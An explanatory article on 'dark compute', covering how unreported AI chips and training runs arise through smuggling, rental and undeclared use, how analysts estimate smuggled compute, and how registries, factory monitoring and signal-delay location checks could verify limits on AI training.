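# Dark compute: how chip location tracking and hardware checks could limit unreported AI training

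## What unreported compute is

Dark compute is computing power that could train artificial intelligence (AI) but is unknown to the people meant to oversee it. It includes smuggled chips, unreported data centres, and unreported work on known machines. The United States government looks for it because American law restricts which countries may obtain the most advanced chips. Researchers who design international agreements to limit AI training worry that a state could sign one and then break it on machines unknown to the other parties.

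An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor designed for the arithmetic that AI models need. The best known are data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Developers use these chips first to train a model and then to run it to answer requests, which is called inference. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes two stages of training: pretraining, in which the model learns from text, and reinforcement learning, which teaches it to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant. Because the same chips can do both training and inference, finding a building full of them does not show which they are being used for.

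Training also takes data and algorithms, which a regulator could in principle track, but Sastry, Heim and Belfield (2024) consider computing power a particularly effective point of intervention. Part of the reason is that stored data and algorithms take up very little space, while electricity, which could also be measured, has too many other uses, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Large numbers of chips need large buildings and a lot of power, which is why an article in War on the Rocks, a security policy magazine, treats the monitoring of training compute as the most straightforward limit to verify. Chips also have to be manufactured and installed, whereas a stolen algorithm can be copied for free.

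### How much computing a cluster can do

Analysts measure the size of a training run in FLOP (floating-point operations). One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication, and the largest runs take more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents (H100e). The H100 is an Nvidia chip with a peak speed of roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and a chip twice as fast counts as two H100e.

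The total for a run follows from four numbers:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice, since they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory and from each other. For 100,000 H100e at 40% utilisation over 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the sum is:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

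Smaller clusters scale down in proportion.

| Cluster (H100e) | FLOP in 100 days | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 29 days | 289 days |
| 1,000 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 289 days | about 8 years |

Someone with few chips could in theory compensate by training for longer, but they would fall behind as frontier models use more compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

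The inputs are also less certain than they look. Peak speed depends on the number format, and an H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. *Article V* of a draft treaty to halt dangerous AI development, published on the website If Anyone Builds It, assumes 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, and estimates that 16 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. On the assumptions in the table above, the same chips would need five years.

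For comparison, the largest known training run in Epoch AI's data is Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 H100e would need about 145 days to do that much computation, and a cluster of 10,000 would need about four years. Grok-3, in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI put above 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch AI extrapolates that there will be around 30 such models by the start of 2027. Most of these figures are outside estimates, and some are rough. Epoch AI gives 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, but labels that figure speculative and thinks the true value is probably between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶.

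In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had pushed the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took much less. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reported the disclosure along with a forecast by Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, that a developer might stay at the frontier in future without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP.

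That brings frontier training much closer to the size of a cluster that someone might hide. A secret site with 10,000 H100e could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in under ten months. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called the news really bad for agreements that rely on checking compute, and noted that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied that he was less sure, because "most" models may not include the biggest ones, which could have used more. He supposes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Fable 5.0, and about 1.5 × 10²⁷ for a run that Anthropic has put off until January 2027. Those are one commenter's guesses, but his main point doesn't rely on them. He argues that the damage to such agreements depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities turn out to need.

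A hidden project could match a Claude model at the price in the table only if its algorithms were as good as Anthropic's. The formula also gives the cost of only the final training run, which is the least a project could spend, and a hidden project would have to pay for more than that. An AI researcher quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says companies use much of their compute for experiments to find out which training methods work. Kaplan, in the account by 机器之心, still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research for a similar reason.

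### Hidden from whom

Whether a cluster counts as dark depends on whose rules apply. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set their threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶ FLOP, as 机器之心 notes. The European Union's AI Act sets one at around 10²⁵ FLOP, and a provider that exceeds it must notify the EU's AI Office, as the LessWrong post *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* explains. A developer that offers a model in Europe after training it with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10,000 H100e for 145 days, would have to report it there, but the training run would fall below the threshold in both American states.

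A stricter regime would require more owners to report their chips. Suppose a university laboratory owns 100 H100s. It would need about 80 years to train a model of 10²⁶ FLOP, so neither American law applies to it, and it can lawfully leave its chips unreported. The draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It would set the threshold for monitored clusters at 16 H100e. The laboratory has about six times that many, so it would violate the treaty by not reporting them.

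Compute can also be dark to one government but declared under an international agreement. For example, a cluster of smuggled Nvidia chips in China is dark to the US Department of Commerce. If China reported the cluster to inspectors under an international agreement, it would be declared compute under that agreement, however the chips got there.

*Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) sorts hidden models, rather than hidden chips, in a similar way. A model can be "below" a reporting threshold and so legitimately go unreported, "above" the threshold but improperly reported, or "outside" the jurisdiction but still used over the internet by people inside it. Only in the second case has someone broken a reporting rule, though the overseer may know equally little about all three kinds of model.

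Dark compute, in the broad sense, is any AI computing capacity, or any use of it, that the overseers of a given regime do not know about. This covers several categories that sources describe in different ways, as the term is not settled. *The Invisible Supercomputer Fueling Chinas AI Ambitions*, a polemical web article, uses "dark compute" much more narrowly, for a reserve of repurposed consumer hardware that it attributes to China. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, an investigation for the research group C4ADS, uses "covert" for restricted chips that reach China. The literature on verifying agreements mostly uses "undeclared" for compute that its owner or user has not reported to whoever oversees the rule.

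### Undeclared chips, undeclared work and undisclosed users

Baker and colleagues give the most careful ordering of the ways to hide compute, adapted from an International Atomic Energy Agency framework. In the nuclear precedent, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes it, states first declare how much nuclear material they hold and where. Inspectors then check these declarations and separately look for undeclared facilities.

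Baker and colleagues apply the same logic to large-scale AI computing, by which they mean thousands of high-end chips working for several months. The chips may sit in many places, so long as one body controls them. Their Subgoal 1 is to verify that the declared uses of compute follow the rules. Subgoal 2 is to verify that there are no undeclared uses, and it splits in two:

- Subgoal 2.A: no undeclared large-scale uses of declared clusters.
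- Subgoal 2.B: no undeclared large-scale clusters.

If all declared large-scale uses of compute comply and there are no undeclared ones, then all large-scale uses comply. Subgoal 2 is meant to rule out the undeclared uses, known as dark compute.

Chips that nobody declared belong under 2.B. Smuggled chips are the clearest current example. Kondi used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate records to trace how restricted Nvidia chips probably reach users in China. Undeclared chips can be housed in a secret building or in part of a data centre that the overseers already know about. Baker and colleagues list these as separate problems. Inspectors can count the racks in a known data centre, but they have to find a secret building first.

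Declared chips can also do undeclared work, which is the concern of 2.A. No international agreement yet requires operators to declare what their clusters do, so this example is hypothetical. An operator registers 20,000 H100e as serving a chatbot, then secretly uses 5,000 of them to train a new model for 100 days, which yields about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A location check would find nothing wrong, because every chip is at its registered location. Compute accounting, which checks whether the declared tasks explain all the working time of the declared chips, might expose the operator. The operator could also report those hours but falsely describe the training run as customer service. Baker and colleagues place such false descriptions under Subgoal 1, but compute accounting also depends on the descriptions being accurate.

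Compute can also go unreported when chips are declared but their user is not. Owner and user are often different companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the compute developers use separately from what they own, because some of them mainly rent. The best-known case of an undisclosed user is Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company with deep ties to China. According to Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, it spent at least $4.6 billion on Nvidia servers, which it intended to lease to Chinese firms, including Alibaba. A register that listed Megaspeed as the owner and gave the correct address for every server would not show whose models the servers were training.

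This kind of renting can be legal. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a US agency was mapping how Chinese AI firms lawfully rent Nvidia chips overseas, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to the gap. This compute is dark even where no one has broken a rule, because the agency had to investigate to find out about it. Rental fits best under 2.A in Baker and colleagues' scheme, because they would have both the owners and the users of large clusters make declarations. Rental also makes it harder to assign blame, since a violation may be the fault of the user, the owner or both. Baker and colleagues suggest a duty to report, so that a cloud company that should have noticed a violation but did not report it would look complicit.

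Someone who wants to cheat needs only one of these routes and will presumably take the one least likely to be discovered. So Baker and colleagues treat a regime as about as strong as its weakest subgoal. But they admit that a cheat could combine computing time from declared machines and a hidden site, keeping each amount under the limit for "large-scale" while the total exceeds it. To prevent this, they suggest leaving a margin, for instance by setting the threshold for each subgoal at half the overall one.

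### Export control and an agreement to limit training

Chip tracking has at least two purposes, which differ in what the overseer must find out and in who helps.

Kondi writes that since 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has used export controls to limit China's access to advanced chips that depend on American technology. The bureau's main problem is diversion, the movement of a chip from its approved buyer or place to one that is not approved. To address this, the bureau needs to know where a chip is and who holds it, but mostly does not need to know what the chip computes. It has no authority over chips that China designs and makes without American inputs. Nvidia and its lawful customers have to cooperate because they are subject to American law or want to keep buying chips. Smugglers will not cooperate, and the state where the chips end up has little reason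 to. Any check therefore has to work remotely, on chips whose holders do not want them found.

An agreement to limit training would require much more. *Summary* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, gives three goals for verification: tracking chips, verifying that the tracked chips are not doing large-scale training, and certifying evaluations of models. Verification would have to cover every advanced chip, including those a state makes for itself, but the overseers would also have access that no export official has. MIRI envisages international inspectors visiting data centres to count the chips and examine them for tampering, perhaps as under the START nuclear treaties. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, two rival states would trace existing chips, partly through the customer records of Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC, and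 move them to licensed data centres open to each other's auditors.

Inspections are difficult because the state that lets the inspectors in is also the main suspect. It can use a government's resources to hide chips, unlike a smuggling ring, which has to hide from governments. The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website acknowledges that gathering a country's chips into monitored sites may not be enough if that country tries to undermine the process. The treaty therefore also relies on intelligence work and challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspect site at another party's request.

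The tolerance for error also differs. For the Bureau of Industry and Security, every intercepted shipment is a gain, even if others get through, because the aim is to keep China's total down. A party to an agreement has to worry about a single hidden cluster large enough to break the limit, and that size depends on the limit. A secret site of 1,000 H100e would take eight years to exceed a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, but only a month to exceed a cap of 10²⁴.

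## Where untracked chips come from and how many there are

Anyone who wants a hidden cluster first has to get chips without the overseers noticing. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, so counting the chips at the factory would be fairly easy. Tracking them afterwards is harder, because a chip can change hands several times before anyone switches it on.

### From the factory to the user

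Nvidia designs chips, but other companies manufacture them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a supply chain that begins with very few companies. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that supplies the processors with data. TSMC also dominates packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into a finished chip. Companies such as Dell and Super Micro then build the chips into servers, which they sell to users or to distributors and resellers.

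Jacob Feldgoise, who studies chip tracking at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), thinks the supply chain between a chip's designer and its user helps smugglers. He told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that every sale along the way is an opportunity to divert the chips. The factories are also outside the United States, which makes it hard for American police to notice or stop a diversion.

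The early sales leave good records. But Nvidia often sells through server makers and distributors, and it books the revenue when it delivers to them, according to Epoch AI's notes on its chip ownership data. Nvidia's accounts may therefore show that a server maker took the chips without showing who ended up running them. The server maker has a record of the next buyer, who may have a record of the one after that. If one reseller lies about a customer, these records no longer lead to whoever has the chips.

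Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling would produce this kind of mismatch, but the mismatch doesn't prove smuggling, since customs offices can classify the same goods differently and many servers contain no AI chips.

### How smugglers get chips into China

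In the largest prosecution so far, US prosecutors in March 2026 charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro, and two other men with conspiring to send the company's servers to China. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Liaw and a manager in Taiwan had a company in Southeast Asia order the servers as though for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States and shipped them to Taiwan, then to the buyer elsewhere in the region. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The buyer spent about $2.5 billion on servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth allegedly went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

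Super Micro's compliance team audited the buyer in August 2025, and the Commerce Department also inspected it. Prosecutors say the conspirators filled a warehouse with non-working replica servers after the real ones had left for China. Security cameras filmed the third defendant, a broker named Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. An inspector who only compared the stickers with the sales records might have found nothing wrong.

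Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026, Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the Taiwan manager has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme. In August 2026, Taiwan indicted nine people for allegedly forging export documents, reportedly including a senior manager at Nvidia, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026).

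Other cases also involve false paperwork and shipment through a third country. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) accuses the owner of a small Californian technology company of using both to send servers to China. He has not yet stood trial.

In the investigation for C4ADS, Kondi found two pathways that involve much smaller sums. Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Companies without the proper credentials supplied the chips as part of larger contracts. Most of the buyers have ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. Trade data also showed 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, sent through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

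Together these come to about $15 million, or 0.6% of what the buyer in the Super Micro case spent. Kondi thinks the findings almost certainly understate the true volume, because the government records cover only six months and the totals include only chips that a document names. They would omit a server that a smuggler described as something else on the customs form.

Kondi's other pathway is a company whose real owners are hard to identify. The example is Megaspeed, a Singaporean firm that spent $4.6 billion on Nvidia hardware. It imported at least 136,000 GPUs, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, but the shortfall alone doesn't show where they are.

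### How much computing power has reached China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) collects cases like these from indictments and press reports. The cases involved about 157,000 chips by the end of 2025. Many were newer and faster than an H100, so their combined computing power was about 282,000 H100e. Super Micro accounts for 141,000 of that, Megaspeed for 111,000, and the other ten cases together for about a tenth. If Megaspeed's missing chips were found in a warehouse in Malaysia, the total would fall by almost 40%.

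Feldgoise says the known schemes set a minimum for the total. Epoch AI, however, says its sum is neither a minimum nor a maximum, because courts have not tested most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. It still thinks the true total is almost certainly higher than 300,000 H100e, since much smuggling goes unnoticed.

Epoch AI estimates the quantity of smuggled chips in two ways. One estimate covers chips diverted from the legitimate supply chain, and the other covers chips resold on the grey market inside China, where selling them is legal. A smuggled chip normally goes through both steps, so the two totals should roughly agree.

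On the diversion side, Epoch AI first discounts the cases for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never arrived. It then divides by the share of smuggling that it thinks has come to light:

total smuggled = confirmed part of the known cases ÷ detection rate

Nobody knows the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI uses a median of 25% and a 90% interval of 10% to 80%, although the upper bound is 60% in a footnote. It bases these figures partly on the detection rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because investigators who catch a repeat offender can often uncover earlier shipments. That seems reasonable, but chip smugglers may be better or worse at hiding than tax evaders.

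A simplified calculation shows how much depends on this number. The diversion estimate has a median of about 530,000 H100e. With a detection rate of 25%, that implies that about 130,000 H100e of the known cases survive the discounts. Keeping the 130,000 fixed and changing only the detection rate gives:

- 80% detected: about 165,000 H100e in total
- 25% detected: about 530,000
- 10% detected: about 1.3 million

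This is most of the width of Epoch AI's interval for diversion, which runs from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI's estimate from resales multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells in a year. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each generally selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling without a dealer. The result is about 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. These inputs come largely from journalists who talked to dealers, and dealers may exaggerate their sales.

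Epoch AI combines the two estimates, giving more weight to the diversion estimate, to get a median of 660,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The combined estimate is more precise than either one alone, but some of that precision comes from the averaging. The evidence for the two estimates also overlaps, since five cases appear in both lists.

The median estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power, roughly a third of China's, and about as much as xAI had at the time. At the upper end, China would have smuggled more computing power than it bought legally or made itself. These figures exclude chips outside China that Chinese companies rent remotely.

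### Why the published estimates differ

Other estimates look quite different at first, partly because some count chips and others count H100e. In work for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist used simulations to estimate that about 140,000 chips reached China in 2024. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk built on their work in an estimate that also covers 2025. Epoch AI converts all three estimates into both units, with 90% intervals in brackets.

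| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The chip counts differ from the H100e counts because the smuggled chips are a mix of models. An A100, an older Nvidia chip, counts as about a third of an H100, while Epoch AI's figures imply that a B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, counts as about two and a half. CNAS estimated that about a third of the chips smuggled in 2024 were A100s, so its chip count is higher than its H100e count. Epoch AI estimates that about half of those smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, so its H100e count is higher than its chip count.

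Tavenner cites an estimate of over 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025 without naming its author. This is probably Epoch AI's estimate of 466,000 chips. If so, it covers the same smuggling as the 660,000 H100e estimate. ChinaTalk's figure of 452,000 is closer, but it is measured in H100e, not chips.

All the intervals overlap, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI took its resale method from CNAS. If CNAS's assumptions about Chinese dealers were wrong, the error would affect all three estimates.

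### Counting what is left over

Smuggling estimates begin with the cases that someone has noticed. An overseer can also begin with everything the factories made and subtract whatever it can explain:

unaccounted chips = produced − traced − retired

"Traced" means the overseer knows who owns the chip, and "retired" means the chip no longer works. This method needs no assumption about detection rates. It also covers chips that nobody smuggled, such as those a government bought legally and then hid.

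Koopmanschap and Barten supply figures for the first two terms, using Epoch AI's data. The world had produced 20.2 million chips, and Epoch AI could attribute 15.7 million of them to a particular company. They give no figure for retired chips, so the sum is:

20.2 million − 15.7 million − 0 = 4.5 million

Of the remainder, 1.12 million belong to unspecified customers in China and 3.36 million to other owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of this, leaving "on the order of a million" unaccounted for.

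The estimate is given in "chips", but the unit is almost certainly H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100e, roughly 25% of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. It also puts Chinese companies' share of total computing power at just over 5%, which matches 1.12 million out of 20.2 million (5.5%). An earlier figure in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* fits too. Epoch AI puts sales through the third quarter of 2025 at about 16 million H100e, and the larger total includes one more quarter. If the missing million H100e were all B200s, there would be only about 400,000 physical chips to find.

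The figure of one million is Koopmanschap and Barten's uncalculated judgement of how far tracing could go. It is plausible because most of the 3.36 million probably belongs to ordinary companies that Epoch AI has not listed separately. Epoch AI mentions smaller cloud companies, national computing projects and scientific laboratories. One of the cloud companies, CoreWeave, probably owns more computing power than xAI, so its records alone might account for over 600,000 H100e.

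The "traced" figure of 15.7 million is an estimate, since nobody followed individual chips. Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's statements that its largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, then divides that half among them using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending. If Nvidia's chips made up 12 million of the 20.2 million H100e, an error of five percentage points in the largest customers' share would move 600,000 H100e into or out of the untraced remainder.

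Retired chips add to the uncertainty because Epoch AI counts everything that owners have acquired since 2022, including chips that have since failed. If 2% had failed, that would explain about 400,000 H100e, but a cheat could also hide that many working H100e by claiming they had failed.

Epoch AI's figure for China leaves out smuggled chips, but Nvidia still sold them, so most are probably already included in the 3.36 million. Adding 660,000 smuggled H100e to the missing million would therefore count many of them twice.

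Even a perfect calculation would show only how much compute could be hidden, not how it is distributed, and a million missing H100e spread over thousands of small owners would be much less worrying than one secret site. But a site of 10,000 H100e, which could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in under ten months, would need only 1% of the missing million, or 0.05% of everything produced, so the calculation would have to be extremely accurate to rule one out.

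### Factory monitoring, registries and customer records

Better records could improve each term of the equation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out how. This full draft agreement, written for MIRI, closely resembles the treaty text on the If Anyone Builds It website and assumes that the United States and China would lead the effort together. A technical body would coordinate the inspections and keep the records.

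Factory monitoring would let inspectors count the chips produced instead of estimating the number. They would follow each new chip from the manufacture of its processor and memory, through packaging, testing and assembly, to its installation in a declared data centre. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The draft's model is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles leaving a missile plant. Chips are much smaller than missiles and harder to identify from the outside, though Scher and colleagues say that large memory and specialised circuits distinguish AI chips from phone chips.

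Because only a few companies make the memory and package the chips, inspectors could also compare counts from different stages of production. If a memory maker shipped enough for a million chips and the packaging plant reported 900,000, someone would have to explain the difference.

Monitoring that starts now cannot cover chips already sold, and the stock is growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024. Every year of delay adds many chips to trace later. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip went straight into a monitored site, inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

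A chip registry records each chip's identity, owner and approved location, and would keep track of which chips are currently traced. Under the draft, governments would have 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100e, listing the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. They would update the register at least every 90 days. Owners would need approval to move chips, governments would give at least 14 days' notice of the move, and inspectors could watch it.

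The draft's definition of "retired" is just as strict. A broken or surplus chip counts as working until the technical body has certified its destruction, and nobody may salvage or resell its parts without permission. Otherwise an owner could report working chips as scrap, or someone could buy broken ones and repair them. Under this definition, the zero for retired chips in the calculation above would be correct until inspectors certified the first chip's destruction.

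Customer records would help account for chips that left the factory years ago. Investigators could ask Nvidia, AMD, Huawei and server makers such as Dell and Super Micro for several years of sales records, then compare them with what owners declare. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States needs a "Know Your Customer" scheme or something similar even for its current export rules, because without customer information it cannot tell how buyers get around them.

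None of these records would have stopped the alleged Super Micro scheme on its own. The sales records named a real company as the buyer, and a registry based on them would have listed the servers at its warehouse. The dummy servers had matching serial-number stickers. Registries narrow the search to chips whose entries are missing or contradictory, but someone still has to check that a chip is at its listed location.

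### Gathering the chips that already exist

Scher and colleagues go further and propose moving nearly all existing AI chips to monitored sites. They consider this the only currently feasible option short of destroying the chips, because existing chips lack the security features inspectors would need to monitor them remotely.

Each government would first require owners in its country to report any cluster above the limit of 16 H100e. It would then compare the reports with sales records, interview data-centre technicians and inspect suspicious buildings. Police could look for unreported chips by posing as buyers on the black market and watching repair shops. Governments could also buy chips from their owners, including broken ones at a lower price, or offer cheap electricity to owners who moved their chips to an approved site.

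Most of the computing power would not have to move. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100e could stay in place if their owners installed the required monitoring and security. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100e would move to larger sites, but their owners would still own the chips and use them over the internet, as cloud customers do.

The deadline for registering a cluster depends on how quickly it could break the rules. The draft forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, Scher and colleagues calculate that 10,000 H100e could reach that total in 1.2 days, 1,000 in 12 days, 100 in 117 days and 16 in two years. An appendix proposes that governments register clusters of these sizes by day 1, day 10, day 100 and year 2 respectively, so that most would be on record before they could finish a forbidden run. This schedule conflicts with the main text,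 which gives 120 days for every cluster above the limit. The appendix's longer schedule for small clusters is probably more realistic, since Scher and colleagues expect that clusters below 100 H100e may be quite difficult to find.

According to the notes on If Anyone Builds It, a staged approach could give states more opportunities to hide chips and set up secret data centres. A government that expected to declare its small clusters last could break up a large one into smaller ones in the meantime. The draft prohibits this, but inspectors could detect the breakup only if they already knew about the original cluster.

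An owner could keep up to 16 H100e, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites, as long as nobody combined them into a larger cluster. Governments would only have to make "reasonable efforts" to watch for people buying up loose chips. Scher and colleagues chose not to require every chip to be registered because they expect few loose ones to be left once the clusters are on record.

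The other parties would also have to believe the result. They could check samples of the sales records. Scher and colleagues think this would provide some assurance even against secret government projects, since those probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. The check works best for chips sold by a foreign company, because a suspected government that also controls the factory can influence both the records and the search.

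### Chips made outside American control

Huawei, the Chinese technology company, is the most important example. Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia over the previous year as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least by the chips' rated speed. The change followed tighter US rules on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Epoch AI assigns all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers because it has no evidence of significant sales elsewhere, but it does not break them down by company.

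A registry under American law could list every Nvidia chip in the world and still miss all of Huawei's. An agreement to limit training would need China's help to include Huawei's chips, because only China could let inspectors into the factories and order Huawei to hand over its customer records.

Outsiders can still learn something from the equipment and materials a factory needs. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, because it would be too large and complex. A known factory underreporting its output seems the greater danger. If one made a million H100e a year and reported 950,000, the missing 50,000 would appear in no sales record. If gathered in one place, they could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months.

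China would have the same problem with the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Google's own chips, called TPUs, total almost 4 million H100e, and until recently Google kept almost all of them for itself and its cloud customers. Chinese inspectors would find few sales to trace, so they would need access to Google's records and to the companies that manufacture for it.

Much of that manufacturing, like Nvidia's, is in Taiwan, which could not easily sign an agreement alongside China. Scher and colleagues suggest copying an arrangement used for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

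## How a chip's location is checked by signal delay

Inspectors cannot keep visiting millions of chips to check that each is where the registry lists it. The main proposal for checking them remotely is ping-based location verification. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows the chip is near the server.

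Most earlier work on this kind of timing was about cloud storage, where a customer may want proof that a company has not moved their files to another country. Brass and Aarne (2024) adapted it to AI chips in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They write that finding a chip that could be anywhere in the world still has unsolved problems, especially if its holder is cheating. Showing that a chip is not in a restricted country is easier, and they think chip designers could start doing that soon with software alone.

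### The exchange step by step

1. The manufacturer stores a secret key inside each chip. A registry holds the matching public key and the chip's approved location.
2. A landmark server sends the chip a random number that nobody has used before.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The landmark server records how long the reply took and uses the public key to check the signature.
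5. The server converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.
6. The overseer draws a circle of that radius around the landmark and compares it with the registered location and with the borders of restricted countries.

The signature shows which chip replied. Without it, the owner could put an ordinary computer next to the landmark and have it answer for a chip in another country. The random number must be new each time, or the owner could collect signed replies in advance and store them on that computer. Both protections depend on the signing key staying inside the chip, since anyone who extracted it could sign replies elsewhere.

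It also matters whether the chip or the landmark server does the timing. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Scott Best of the chip-security company Rambus explains how the result could be faked if a chip measures its own distance from public servers. Someone could put the chip in a private data centre beside fake servers, and its measurements would place it a few milliseconds from Google. Best proposes making the servers prove their identity too. If the landmark server does the timing, the chip does not need an accurate clock.

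A later design memo, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, adds practical details. Most AI chips cannot run the exchange themselves, so the machine's central processor (CPU) has to pass the messages. The CPU must be able to relay the chip's signatures but not produce them. The owner also has to let the messages through the data centre's firewall, so the check needs the owner's cooperation. Once the chip has connected to one landmark server, that server sends the chip's address to other landmarks near the chip's claimed location, and each takes its own measurements.

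Nvidia's existing chips probably need no new hardware for location checks. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a former firmware engineer at Intel, says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that Nvidia already stores a secret key on the chip. He doesn't expect the necessary firmware update to be much work. Scher and colleagues are more pessimistic about monitoring existing chips remotely, but checking what a chip computes demands far more of the chip than signing a number for a location check.

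### From reply time to distance

The message has to reach the chip and return, and the chip needs some time to sign it. The limit on the distance is therefore:

distance ≤ (round-trip time − minimum processing time) × signal speed ÷ 2

The processing time that the verifier subtracts has to be the shortest the chip could need. If the verifier subtracts a typical 2 ms but the chip can sometimes sign in 1 ms, the calculation could leave out 1 ms of travel time, and the chip could be up to 150 km farther away than the formula allows. A verifier who is unsure of the minimum can subtract nothing. The circle will then be larger than necessary, but the chip will still be inside it.

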